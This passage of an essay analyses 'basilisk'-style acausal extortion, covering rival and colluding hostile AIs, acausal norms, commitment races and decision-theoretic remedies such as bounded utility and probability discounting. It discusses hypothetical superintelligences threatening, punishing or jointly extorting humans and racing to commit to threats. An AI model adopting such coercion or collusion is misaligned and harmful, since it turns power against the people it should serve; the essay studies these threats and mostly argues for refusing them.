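But a dominant AI would have nobody to stop it from punishing people. Horosphere's April 2026 post considers the opposite case, in which a hostile AI might one day meet a friendly one from another planet that would attack it for having harmed the people who built it. If the hostile AI expected to lose a millionth of its territory, punishing people would have to raise its chance of existing by about a millionth to be worthwhile. With the earlier figure of one in a billion for one person's help, the threat would have to win over about a thousand people. Horosphere replied that friendly AIs might be too few to win such a fight, or too far away to ever meet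 the hostile one.

Interstice argued that making one AI more likely makes another less likely. Horosphere suggested in reply that a slightly different superintelligence might regard itself as the same being, as a person does after losing a brain cell. Interstice responded that if people can only alter the AI slightly, it has no reason to threaten them. Horosphere said the AI might care about tiny changes in its chance of controlling a large part of the universe. Interstice replied that whichever AI lost that chance would care too, and that the discussion was now repeating itself.

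Suppose the hundred AIs form four groups of 25, and every member of a group gives credit for help to any other member. Helping one AI then removes 250 units of expected loss instead of 10, so helping is well worth it again. But if the members are similar enough to credit each other's help, they would hardly care which of them takes control. They would want people to help the group against the other 75 AIs, and those 75 would have a reason to deter that help.

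An exception arises when the alternative to an AI is no superintelligence at all, because then no rival loses if people hurry to build one. Compliance in Horosphere's sense, speeding up AI development in general, could be help of this kind. Competition protects less against that demand than against a demand to help one particular AI, although a delay might also change which AI people eventually build.

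Horosphere then proposed a much larger coalition, made up of AIs without human values. These AIs might want very different things, but none would mind trading human welfare for a better chance of existing, so they might agree to extort people. Horosphere added that logical decision theories were developed largely to solve cooperation problems, and that it would be surprising if AIs could compete without communicating but couldn't cooperate that way.

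If 60 of the hundred AIs joined such a coalition, helping it would remove 600 units of expected loss, and the AI that punishes yielding would have to be 30 times as likely as before to match that. Interstice saw no reason to expect the coalition, because AIs without human values probably differ from one another as much as they differ from AIs with human values. Horosphere thought these AIs would share goals such as turning as much of the universe as possible into themselves. They can't all achieve that goal, so sharing it also gives them a reason to fight.

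A coalition of punishing AIs would have to agree on which conduct to punish and which members would supply the resources. If they could agree on that, they could also agree to let people fear a punishment that none of them would carry out, which would save resources for all of them. Cooperation among AIs makes a joint demand more plausible, but it doesn't help people distinguish real threats from bluffs.

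### Acausal normalcy

Andrew Critch thinks people who worry about a single powerful AI are considering the wrong kind of relationship. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he begins with a familiar story in which two civilisations that can't communicate simulate each other. One values animal welfare and the other values beautiful paperclips, so the first makes some paperclips and the second gives some animals happy lives. Each civilisation's simulation of the other has to include the other's simulation of it, and so on without end.

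Critch thinks short proofs would take far less computation. He also expects advanced agents to pay more attention to what many agents would value than to bargains with any one of them. He imagines a society whose members help decide what all of them will tolerate, sometimes by refusing certain kinds of trade. In his view, human moral philosophy is already a rough attempt to work out what such a society would accept.

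Reasoning of this sort seems circular, since each agent's decision to keep a norm depends on whether the others will. Critch's answer is Payor's Lemma, a short result in logic. Let *x* be "everyone keeps the norm", and let □*x* mean that someone can prove *x*. Suppose the agents are such that they will all keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. If that fact about them is itself provable, *x* follows in six steps:

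1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), which holds for any statement.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because a proof of *x* also gives a proof of whatever follows from *x*.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, which is the fact about the agents.
4. □*x* → *x*, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because the first four steps are a proof of step 4.
6. *x*, from steps 3 and 5.

The lemma shows how agents could settle on a norm without simulating each other. But it works for any *x*, including "everyone punishes those who refuse to help", so the case for a decent norm has to be made separately.

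Critch suggests that many kinds of agents would accept a rule against crossing boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, without consent. They would accept it because any agent needs some boundary to exist and function, and because others can easily recognise a boundary. A norm against extortion would fit well with this rule. It would apply to everyone without requiring them to agree on whose goals are best. It could be stable because even a very powerful agent might one day meet a stronger one and want the same protection.

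Interstice gave a related reason: extortion leaves the parties worse off than they could have been. That is true when a threatener carries out a punishment, because punishing uses up resources and harms the victim. But a successful threat may waste very little, since the victim hands something over. Agents who expected to extort successfully more often than they were extorted would therefore have less reason to support the norm, and nobody knows how many such agents there are.

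### Who the norms would protect

A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* argued that most members of this society might be AIs that other civilisations had built by accident, which would make its norms even harder to predict. Another thought that norms might hold between experienced agents but not help a species as unprepared as ours. Critch largely agreed. He had already written that AIs wouldn't automatically discover or obey such norms, and that the norms don't solve the problem of making AI safe.

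*Worrying less about acausal extortion* calls Critch's view unsettled but useful. The post compares humanity to a child in a room of adults, some friendly and some not, who have their own laws and relationships. Adults often protect children who have no say in the rules. Horosphere preferred to compare humanity to animals, which people leave out of their bargains because animals can't argue with them. Advanced AIs might similarly agree not to extort one another but leave humans out of the agreement.

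Someone might answer that a norm covering every mind is simpler than one with an exception for less capable minds. Horosphere replied that simplicity can't be the only thing that matters, or every intelligent being would be preoccupied with elementary logic. An AI might also fear that a more advanced mind would exclude it in turn, but Horosphere thought the AI might be confident that no such mind existed.

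But if humans are excluded because they can't follow the reasoning, that inability also makes them poor targets for this kind of extortion. People usually harm animals for food or other uses, not to influence decisions the animals made earlier by predicting human behaviour. AIs might likewise harm people for reasons unrelated to past compliance. That would be a serious danger, but helping one of these AIs in advance wouldn't protect anyone unless that AI chose to reward the help.

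Norms can also protect people who would give in to threats. In a discussion of threats between AIs, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, noted that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it. Another participant doubted that what limits exploitation today would limit a superintelligence. A community of AIs could still protect people by suppressing extortion, even if it couldn't teach them to resist it.

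### Enforcers who answer to other enforcers

A community like that needs a way to enforce its rules, which brings back Horosphere's question about an endless hierarchy of enforcers. If level 0 is the basilisk and each higher level punishes people for obeying the one below, then even levels punish refusing the basilisk and odd levels punish complying with it.

If the penalties are equal and each level is half as likely as the one below, the probabilities partly cancel, leaving two thirds of the basilisk's original probability in favour of complying. In general, if each level is *r* times as likely as the one below, with *r* less than 1, the remainder is the original probability divided by 1 + *r*. If all the levels are equally likely, the running total keeps alternating between the original probability and zero. So an endless hierarchy doesn't make the threats fully cancel, and it favours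 complying if higher levels are less likely.

But the enforcers could oppose the AIs that make threats and leave alone the people who gave in. This would make the basilisk less likely to carry out its punishment, and would not add a new danger for anyone who yielded. Yudkowsky has similarly suggested destroying agents that try to gain leverage by doing the opposite of what others want, but never using their own method against them.

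A general rule can also deal with many levels at once. "Don't give in to any threat" covers threats against people who follow that rule, so nobody needs a separate rule for each level. Someone could still imagine an AI that punishes people for following the rule, but they would have to explain what that AI gains from threatening people who ignore threats.

### The race to commit first

General rules of this kind are most useful if agents adopt them before anyone threatens them, but this creates a problem that Kokotajlo described in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considered agents that look only at the expected consequences of their options and ignore how those options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and they will also adapt to whatever incentives others have already created. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can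 control what the other does.

The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other has done the same. Kokotajlo fears that AIs will commit themselves before they have thought carefully. Two AIs might each resolve to punish bullying, discover much later that they define it differently, and end up at war. He presented his claims as tentative and wasn't certain that the problem was large.

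A commitment race might make the basilisk more plausible. An AI that committed itself early, while still inexperienced, could be stuck punishing people even when this no longer did it any good. But an AI could commit just as rashly to punishing those who yield, so the race makes ill-considered punishment more likely but gives no reason to expect one kind over the other.

Kokotajlo defines "first" by what each agent knows about the other when it chooses, not by the date. People who refuse today have only a story about a commitment an AI might make, whereas a later AI could read records of what they did. These people are like a driver who has never seen whether the other car has a steering wheel. A commenter on the post noted that a commitment is useless unless the other side can learn of it, and that a driver can defeat the trick of removing the wheel by wearing a blindfold.

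In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case, in which two people on an island can read each other's characters perfectly. One always carries out threats, and makes the other a servant by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The servant could escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Parfit thought it rational to become such a person, but not to ignore the threat if the other person forgot about the change and made it anyway. Critics of functional decision theory say much the same about blackmail.

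Yudkowsky didn't think sensible agents would need to race to commit first. Suppose he and another player must divide $10, he considers $5 each fair, and both get nothing if he refuses the other player's demand. If the other player demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than $5, so demanding $6 earns less on average than asking for $5, however early the player committed to it. The basilisk offers nothing in return for help, so an agent using this method would presumably consider the basilisk's fair share to be nothing and always refuse.

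Others in the discussion objected that another agent might have a different idea of fairness and punish Yudkowsky for his. One of them had been working on the problem since 2009 and didn't know how to turn this example into a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed that part of the underlying problem was unsolved.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) offers a later answer; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. It proposes that each side commit before looking at what the other has done, and limit the damage if their demands conflict. Suppose both demand 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If each ends with a share *s*, then *s* = 49 − ½(51 − *s*), so *s* is 47. Together they lose 6 per cent of the pie instead of all of it.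 The rule is much harsher when the demands exceed the pie by more. If both demanded 60 per cent, each would keep only 20.

Within days, the author lost confidence in part of this. An agent might do better by making an exception for opponents who had bound themselves without knowing about it. If so, binding oneself in ignorance could be a winning strategy, and the race might begin again. The author still hoped the rule would stop small conflicts from becoming disasters.

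In a reply under the same post, the author said that these races would arise between superintelligences rather than between a superintelligence and humanity, because an AI that can take what it wants from people has no need to bargain with them. This is a reason to doubt that such an AI would have made threats about what people did before it existed.

### How far this favours refusing

Refusing was better in the model with a hundred AIs, but a small doubt about the model can change that. Suppose a person gives a 1 in 50 chance to all hundred acting as one, so that helping any of them satisfies them all. Helping then removes an expected loss of (0.02 × 1,000) + (0.98 × 10) = 29.8 units. It also adds an expected loss of 20 units from the AI that punishes yielding, so the net gain from helping is 9.8 units. For refusing to be better even if helping took no effort, the person would have to be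 almost certain that the AIs wouldn't cooperate, or think the AI that punishes yielding is more likely than it is in the model.

Even so, the possible gain has fallen from 980 units with a single AI to 9.8, so meeting a demand is no longer worthwhile if it means giving up more than 9.8 units. Splitting a fixed total risk among several AIs can't make helping one of them more valuable than it was when that AI posed the whole risk. A perfect coalition would only restore the original figure. Competition is therefore a reason to refuse, but not a decisive one, and uncertainty about norms and commitment races could strengthen or weaken the case for refusing.

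The reason is stronger when the demand is more specific. Someone who thinks they must help a particular company or design is betting on one AI out of many, and that AI's competitors have a motive to object. Someone who thinks they must speed up AI in general partly avoids this problem, but has to assume that very different AIs would all count the same vague contribution as help.

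## What to do when a tiny difference in probability decides everything

Suppose that, after allowing for rival AIs and mirror scenarios, a person still thinks the threat is slightly more likely than its opposite. The earlier worked example assumed a threat with a probability of one in a billion, penalties of 10¹² units and a loss of 1 unit from complying. When the mirror was one per cent less likely than the threat, complying came out ahead by 9 units. Anyone can make the imagined penalties 1,000 times larger, which increases that lead to 9,999 units although the evidence is the same.

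One reason to distrust this advice is that it comes from adding up the value of every possible outcome, and that sum may not exist if the stakes have no upper limit.

### Sums that never settle

If an act has infinitely many possible outcomes, its expected utility exists only if the terms of the sum shrink fast enough. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered a reasoner that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis (one a computer program could express) that fits the evidence. He proved that if the reasoner's utility function is also computable, its expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded, meaning that its values stay within fixed limits.

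His second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes what happens. The agent must give every computable environment at least some positive probability that a program can calculate, a condition Solomonoff induction can meet. The agent's utility must depend only on what it perceives. A program must also be able to recognise, from a finite run of perceptions, that the eventual utility will be at least a certain amount, and there must be no limit on how large that amount can be. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If a program can also recognise unlimited losses in this way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

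The proof uses a function *B*(*n*), the largest number that any of the first *n* programs on a list produces before stopping. *B* exceeds any computable function infinitely often, however fast that function grows. De Blanc matches these programs with environments whose utility is at least as large as the program's output. The environments become less probable further down the list, but the computable minimum on their probabilities limits how quickly. So the utility multiplied by the probability is at least 1 infinitely often, and a sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge.

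De Blanc thought the condition about perceptions was perhaps the most questionable, because people care about their friends and not just about their perceptions of them. But the condition fits someone frightened of a punishing AI rather well, since they fear what they would experience. If they also think their losses and gains could grow without limit, complying has no defined expected utility, and neither does refusing or any ordinary action, such as eating breakfast. This is a problem for comparing actions by expected utility, and it doesn't support complying.

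*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a related failure, in which an agent can have a well-defined utility function but no best policy. In one example, the agent should take a certain action eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. The paper rules out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous.

### Adding the same terms in a different order

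Some sums have a total that depends on the order of the terms. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, gave the best-known example, the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this first happens on toss *n*, the player receives 2ⁿ ÷ *n* dollars when *n* is odd and pays that amount when *n* is even. The chance of the first heads coming on toss *n* is 1 in 2ⁿ, so multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

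1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …

In this order, the total approaches about 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Now take one positive term and then two negative ones:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Every term still appears exactly once. But 1 − 1/2 is 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 is 1/6, and 1/5 − 1/10 is 1/10, so the series becomes 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …. Each term is half the corresponding term in the original, so the total is also half as large, about 0.347. Chalkdust's *Mathematical con artist* presents this as a swindler's trick, though the arithmetic is sound. *A Puzzle About Sums* states the general theorem, discovered by Bernhard Riemann in the nineteenth century, that we can rearrange a series of this kind to add up to any number. The positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity, so the total depends on how quickly we add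 the positive terms relative to the negative ones.

Pairing each threat with its mirror is also a choice of order, and the order can change the result. Imagine an endless list of threats. The first adds 1 unit to the expected loss from refusing, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Each has a mirror that adds the same amount to the expected loss from complying. If we add them in pairs, each pair sums to zero, so the two sides seem to cancel. If we instead take one threat and then two mirrors each time, refusing comes out ahead by about 0.693 units. If we take two threats and then one mirror, complying comes out ahead by the same amount.

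A threat can have several mirrors, such as an AI that punishes helpers and one that rewards refusers. So even if a threat and its mirror belong together because one reverses the other, somebody still has to choose the pairs. Nover and Hájek reject the idea that one order is privileged. They also reject proposals to restrict decision theory to finitely many possibilities or to bounded utilities.

The order in which the expected losses are added makes no difference to the total if the list is finite or the penalties have a ceiling. The probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios can't add up to more than one, so if no penalty exceeds *H*, the total expected loss can't either. Dependence on order is therefore not an objection to a many-muggers argument with limited stakes, though the argument may fail for other reasons.

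### Comparing gambles that have no expected value

We can sometimes compare two gambles even if neither has an expected value. Every payoff in the Altadena game is one dollar higher than the matching payoff in the Pasadena game, so anyone should prefer the Altadena game. Refusing may be better than complying for the same reason. If every possible punishment is exactly as likely whether we refuse or comply, the only difference is that complying loses 1 unit.

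In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) examines several general theories for making such comparisons. Relative Expectation Theory, which goes back to Mark Colyvan, lines up the outcomes of two gambles from worst to best and averages the differences between them. It ranks the Altadena game one dollar above the Pasadena game. But it can't compare a gamble of this kind with a sure outcome, so it often can't rank the options when an act changes the probability of facing the gamble. Speeding up AI development could be such an act, if the resulting AIs might bring unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms.

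Kenny Easwaran's theory values a gamble at its weak expectation, the number that the average result of many independent plays would very probably be close to. For the Pasadena game, this is again about 0.693. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, object that this ignores some improbable results, and that the value depends on which ones. The game looks infinitely good if we ignore only the worst averages, and infinitely bad if we ignore only the best. Some gambles have no weak expectation, because their averages never become less spread out no matter how often someone plays.

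Wilkinson's own solution is to cut an equal share of probability from each end of the range of outcomes, calculate the ordinary expected value of what remains, and let the shares shrink towards zero. This amounts to choosing an order in which to add up the outcomes. He defends this order by arguing that no other order gives every symmetrical gamble a value equal to its midpoint. A version of the method that compares two options directly would support the answer that pairing gives for the endless list of threats, provided each threat and its mirror had the same probability and penalty.

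His theory has two drawbacks. It violates Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, it remains better when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. It also makes slight asymmetries overwhelmingly important. Wilkinson applies it to a model in which life spreads across space in isolated clusters and the total value of the future has no defined expectation. Any probability of that model above zero leaves the overall expectation undefined too. The theory can still compare options, but if the model leans even slightly towards good futures, a minute improvement in their chances outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now. Similarly, if unlimited punishments were slightly more likely after refusing than after complying, complying would be better under the theory, whatever finite sacrifice it required.

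### Four remedies applied to the same threat

Other proposals limit the influence of remote possibilities. The table applies four of them to the worked example, first with the slightly weaker mirror and then with no mirror. The limit on losses appears twice because the advice depends on where the limit is set.

| Rule | Mirror one per cent less likely | No mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected utility | Comply | Comply |
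| No loss can exceed 10¹⁰ units | Refuse | Comply |
| No loss can exceed 10⁸ units | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ignore probabilities below 1 in 100 million | Refuse | Refuse |
| Leverage penalty, with only one person punished | Comply | Comply |
| Refuse any demand that anyone could make up | Refuse | Refuse |

### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

De Blanc suggested that bounded utility might be the simplest way to guarantee that the sums converge. If the worst possible loss is 10¹⁰ units, the difference between the threat and its mirror is worth at most 0.1 units, so refusing is better. Without the mirror, the threat is worth 10 units, so complying is better. A limit of 10⁸ units reduces the whole threat to 0.1 units, so refusing is better even without the mirror. Under either limit, imagining a worse punishment makes no difference once the loss has reached the limit.

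The limit can be gradual. More money could always add some value, but less and less. Sprenger and Heesen point out that hardly anyone would see a significant difference between 10⁵⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰ dollars, since either sum would buy everything they wanted.

A limit is harder to believe in for suffering. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) observe in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad. Close to the limit, a person would refuse to greatly shorten a period of suffering if doing so made the suffering slightly more likely. A limit on the value of the whole world has a further problem. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies, the world might already be near its upper limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would add almost no value. A limit on how bad one person's life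 can be avoids that objection and is enough to answer a personal threat.

Someone also has to choose the limit. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging*, an online essay, points out that an agent with a high limit remains open to exploitation, while one with a low limit might reach it and have no reason to do more. In the table, lowering the limit from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸ changes the advice for a threat without a mirror, and we can't tell from the evidence about AI which limit is right.

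### Ignoring very small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton, a recent defender of the idea, named it Nicolausian discounting. With a threshold of 1 in 100 million, the probabilities of the threat and its mirror both count as zero, so a person refuses to comply because complying would lose 1 unit. Neither the size of the penalty nor the existence of a mirror affects this decision.

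But the threshold can also make a small difference larger. A threshold of 0.995 in a billion falls between the probability of the threat, 1 in a billion, and that of the mirror, 0.99 in a billion. The person then counts all of the threat and none of the mirror, so complying reduces their expected loss by 1,000 units instead of 10.

Beckstead and Thomas explain that the rule also depends on how we describe the outcomes. An even chance of ten more years of happy life is well above any sensible threshold, but each exact way those years might go is extremely improbable. If we apply the rule to each of these separately, we end up ignoring the whole offer. Similarly, a person could ignore every punishing AI individually and still have to take seriously the chance that one of them will exist.

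*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows how to exploit somebody who treats small probabilities as zero. Suppose a man ignores any probability of 1 in 20 or less. A friend offers to roll a twenty-sided die, paying him a penny for any number from 1 to 19 and taking an enormous sum from him for a 20. The man ignores the 20, keeps playing, and soon loses everything. If he lowers his threshold, the friend can exploit him in the same way using a die with more sides.

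Beckstead and Thomas call their repaired version of the rule tail discounting. It ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and sets aside a small share of probability at each end, using the extremes only to break ties. Because it adds up the chances of everything at least as bad as a given outcome, dividing the threat into many smaller ones no longer changes the result. If the total chance of punishment is below the threshold whether a person complies or refuses, the rule favours refusing. Beckstead and Thomas consider this more defensible than the original rule but still implausible, because making a benefit larger, by any amount, can't make up for a slight fall in its probability that moves it into the part set aside.

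### Doubting claims of enormous influence

The economist Robin Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's 2007 puzzle by arguing that if *X* people exist, only a handful of them could each control what happens to all the rest. Before considering any evidence, a person should therefore assign a probability of about 1 in *X* to being one of that handful, a reduction called the leverage penalty. Multiplying *X* lives by a probability of 1/*X* gives about one life, however large *X* is, so a mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

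In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky describes a mugger who supports his claim by opening a gap in the sky. It is perhaps a billion times more likely to appear if he has the powers he claims, so the probability that he has them rises from 1/*X* to a billion divided by *X*, and the expected benefit rises to a billion lives. The victim hands over five dollars while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this state of mind suspicious, though he prefers it to ignoring the gap in the sky.

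A rigid penalty could also make people reject well-supported science when the science implies that a vast future depends on them. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of global warming, which will affect so many future people that we would have to start by assuming that people now almost certainly can't do anything about it. But evidence can overcome a penalty of that size. Yudkowsky considers a case in which 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life depend on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far. The penalty is then about 1 in 10⁶⁸, and he argues that a person's ordinary experience of living on Earth is more than enough evidence to overcome it.

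Hanson's leverage penalty alone can't guarantee that expected value converges. A 1/*X* chance of saving *X* lives is worth one life, and so is a 1/(*X* + 1) chance of saving *X* + 1 lives, so adding infinitely many such chances gives an infinite total. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with one for complexity, but he still regarded the problem as wide open. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends penalising claims about enormous stakes, while accepting that some long-shot gambles would remain attractive.

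The usual form of the leverage penalty doesn't help with the worked example, because it isn't improbable that a person's choice would affect their own future. The penalty would matter if the AI threatened to punish a trillion other people for one refusal, at a loss of 1 unit each. If the original probability hadn't already accounted for how unlikely one person is to affect so many others, a penalty of a trillion would reduce the expected loss from 1,000 units to a billionth of a unit. Yudkowsky also mentions a version that counts events instead of people. Under that version, a single decision would be unlikely to settle an immensely long future, even for one person.

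### Refusing demands that anyone could make up

The mugger in *Pascal's Muggle* also argues that Yudkowsky would take him seriously if the gap opened in the sky, so Yudkowsky must already give the claim enough credence for such evidence to persuade him. Even that credence, multiplied by the number of lives at stake, would justify paying.

Yudkowsky refuses, saying that if he really saw the gap, he would reconsider whether his first estimate had been wrong, but "you can't just ask me to imagine it." He admits that this is logically incoherent but defends it as reasonable for a mind that can't work out everything its beliefs imply. He also points out that if every claim received the minimum credence the mugger wants, the probabilities of rival claims would add up to more than one.

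This suggests a policy of refusing any demand that someone could have made up without evidence of the threatener's intentions. The basilisk's demand qualifies, because the people who described it had no contact with a future AI. A larger penalty doesn't change the answer, and neither does finding that the mirror scenario is weaker. The policy doesn't apply to an armed robber, whose gun is evidence of intent, or to research showing that a particular AI system is dangerous.

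Someone who gives in to one invented demand will find it hard to refuse the next. A thousand writers could each describe an AI with its own instructions and a large enough penalty. Meeting these demands would take more and more of a person's time and money, and many would conflict with each other.

A person who believes the figures in the worked example also gives up an expected 9 units by following the policy. They must either lower their credence in the threat or accept that they shouldn't always maximise expected utility. It is also unclear where the policy should stop applying, since some accurate warnings begin as speculation. Someone who refuses for now can still look for evidence and change their mind if they find it.

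### The case for following tiny probabilities

Ordinary prudence can require a sacrifice that will almost certainly achieve nothing. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes a woman with a cough that is very likely an allergy. She misses her mother's birthday because of a small chance that she has COVID-19 and might infect her grandfather. "Fanaticism" is the view that such trade-offs have no limit. On this view, for any guaranteed loss and any probability above zero, there is a larger finite loss that would be worth avoiding at that probability by accepting the guaranteed one. Likewise, for any guaranteed gain, there is a larger finite gain that would be worth giving it up for, even at that probability.

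Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness to give up a good outcome for a tiny chance of a vastly better one, and they show how hard this is to avoid. Suppose a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer.

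She can respond in three ways. She can accept the final gamble, which is reckless. She can refuse one of the trades no matter how many years it adds, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid. Or she can deny that betterness is transitive and hold that each ticket is better than the one before it, but the final ticket isn't better than the first. The same trilemma arises for years of suffering, and they think their arguments against timidity are, if anything, stronger in that case.

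One of those arguments begins with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might not give this up for a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any larger number. Suppose a new rescue system would, within that 10 per cent chance, save 10,000 lives, but has a 1 per cent chance of failing and saving only 999. That seems a clear improvement. The next system saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. After a thousand such steps, the system saves nobody when it fails, leaving a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number. If every step was an improvement, the timid person was wrong to refuse.

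Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that people who reject fanaticism have to turn down attractive trades of this kind. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings would depend on remote events that they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. They would also often rank gambles differently from how they already know they would rank them after learning more. Harris's *Summary* illustrates what accepting fanaticism could mean. A donor can give £1,500 either to a charity that supplies malaria nets, which would probably save a life, or to a project to simulate brains that is probably physically impossible. A fanatic would support the simulations if success would be valuable enough.

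Russell replies to the argument about remote events, which relies on separability, the principle that the better of two gambles remains better when we add the same unaffected gamble far away to both. He considers a lottery *W* that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, depending on when a coin first lands heads. Lotteries *X* and *Y* have the same probabilities as *W*, but each outcome has one fewer life, so *W* is better than either. By separability, a copy of *W* here and another in a distant galaxy should be better than *X* here and *Y* there.

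But one extra coin can link the outcomes. On heads, *X* creates one life and *Y* creates one fewer than twice the number *W* creates. On tails, they swap. Each lottery keeps the right probabilities, and *X* and *Y* together always create exactly as many lives as two copies of *W*. Neither combination can therefore be better than the other, so separability leads to a contradiction. Russell finds that restricted versions of separability can still support fanaticism, but that every consistent view is strange. He leaves open whether fanaticism is true.

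Fanaticism alone doesn't favour the basilisk. Someone who gives full weight to every remote possibility has to include the AIs that punish compliance, along with every other remote way of preventing harm or doing good. They still need to know whether AIs that punish compliance are slightly more or less likely than AIs that punish refusal, and there may be no answer if their evidence supports only a range of probabilities.

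### Whether punishing one person involves large enough stakes

Yudkowsky noted that these puzzles don't arise for stakes that fit inside the known universe, a limit he puts at roughly 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he complains that the quintillion (10¹⁸) days of happiness offered by Bostrom's mugger are too few, because he would happily assign a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸ to a stranger having magical powers.

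A long but finite punishment of one person, by an AI limited to the reachable universe, is therefore too small to make the sums diverge. The expected losses have the same total whatever order we add them in. We still have to compare the threat with its mirror, though, and the numbers can be very large. If a century of punishment counted as 1 unit, a penalty of 10⁸⁰ units would make complying worthwhile unless the difference in probability was below 1 in 10⁸⁰. A probability that small is not absurd in itself, since any particular sequence of 266 coin tosses has one, but nobody has shown that the difference in probability between two punishing AIs is that small.

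If an AI punishes in order to gain help, the probability that it carries out its threat should also fall as the threatened punishment gets longer. When a punishment ten times as long takes ten times the resources, the AI has a reason to carry it out only if doing so would have influenced people's past conduct ten times as strongly. How quickly the probability falls depends on how well people can tell an AI that would follow through from one that is bluffing.
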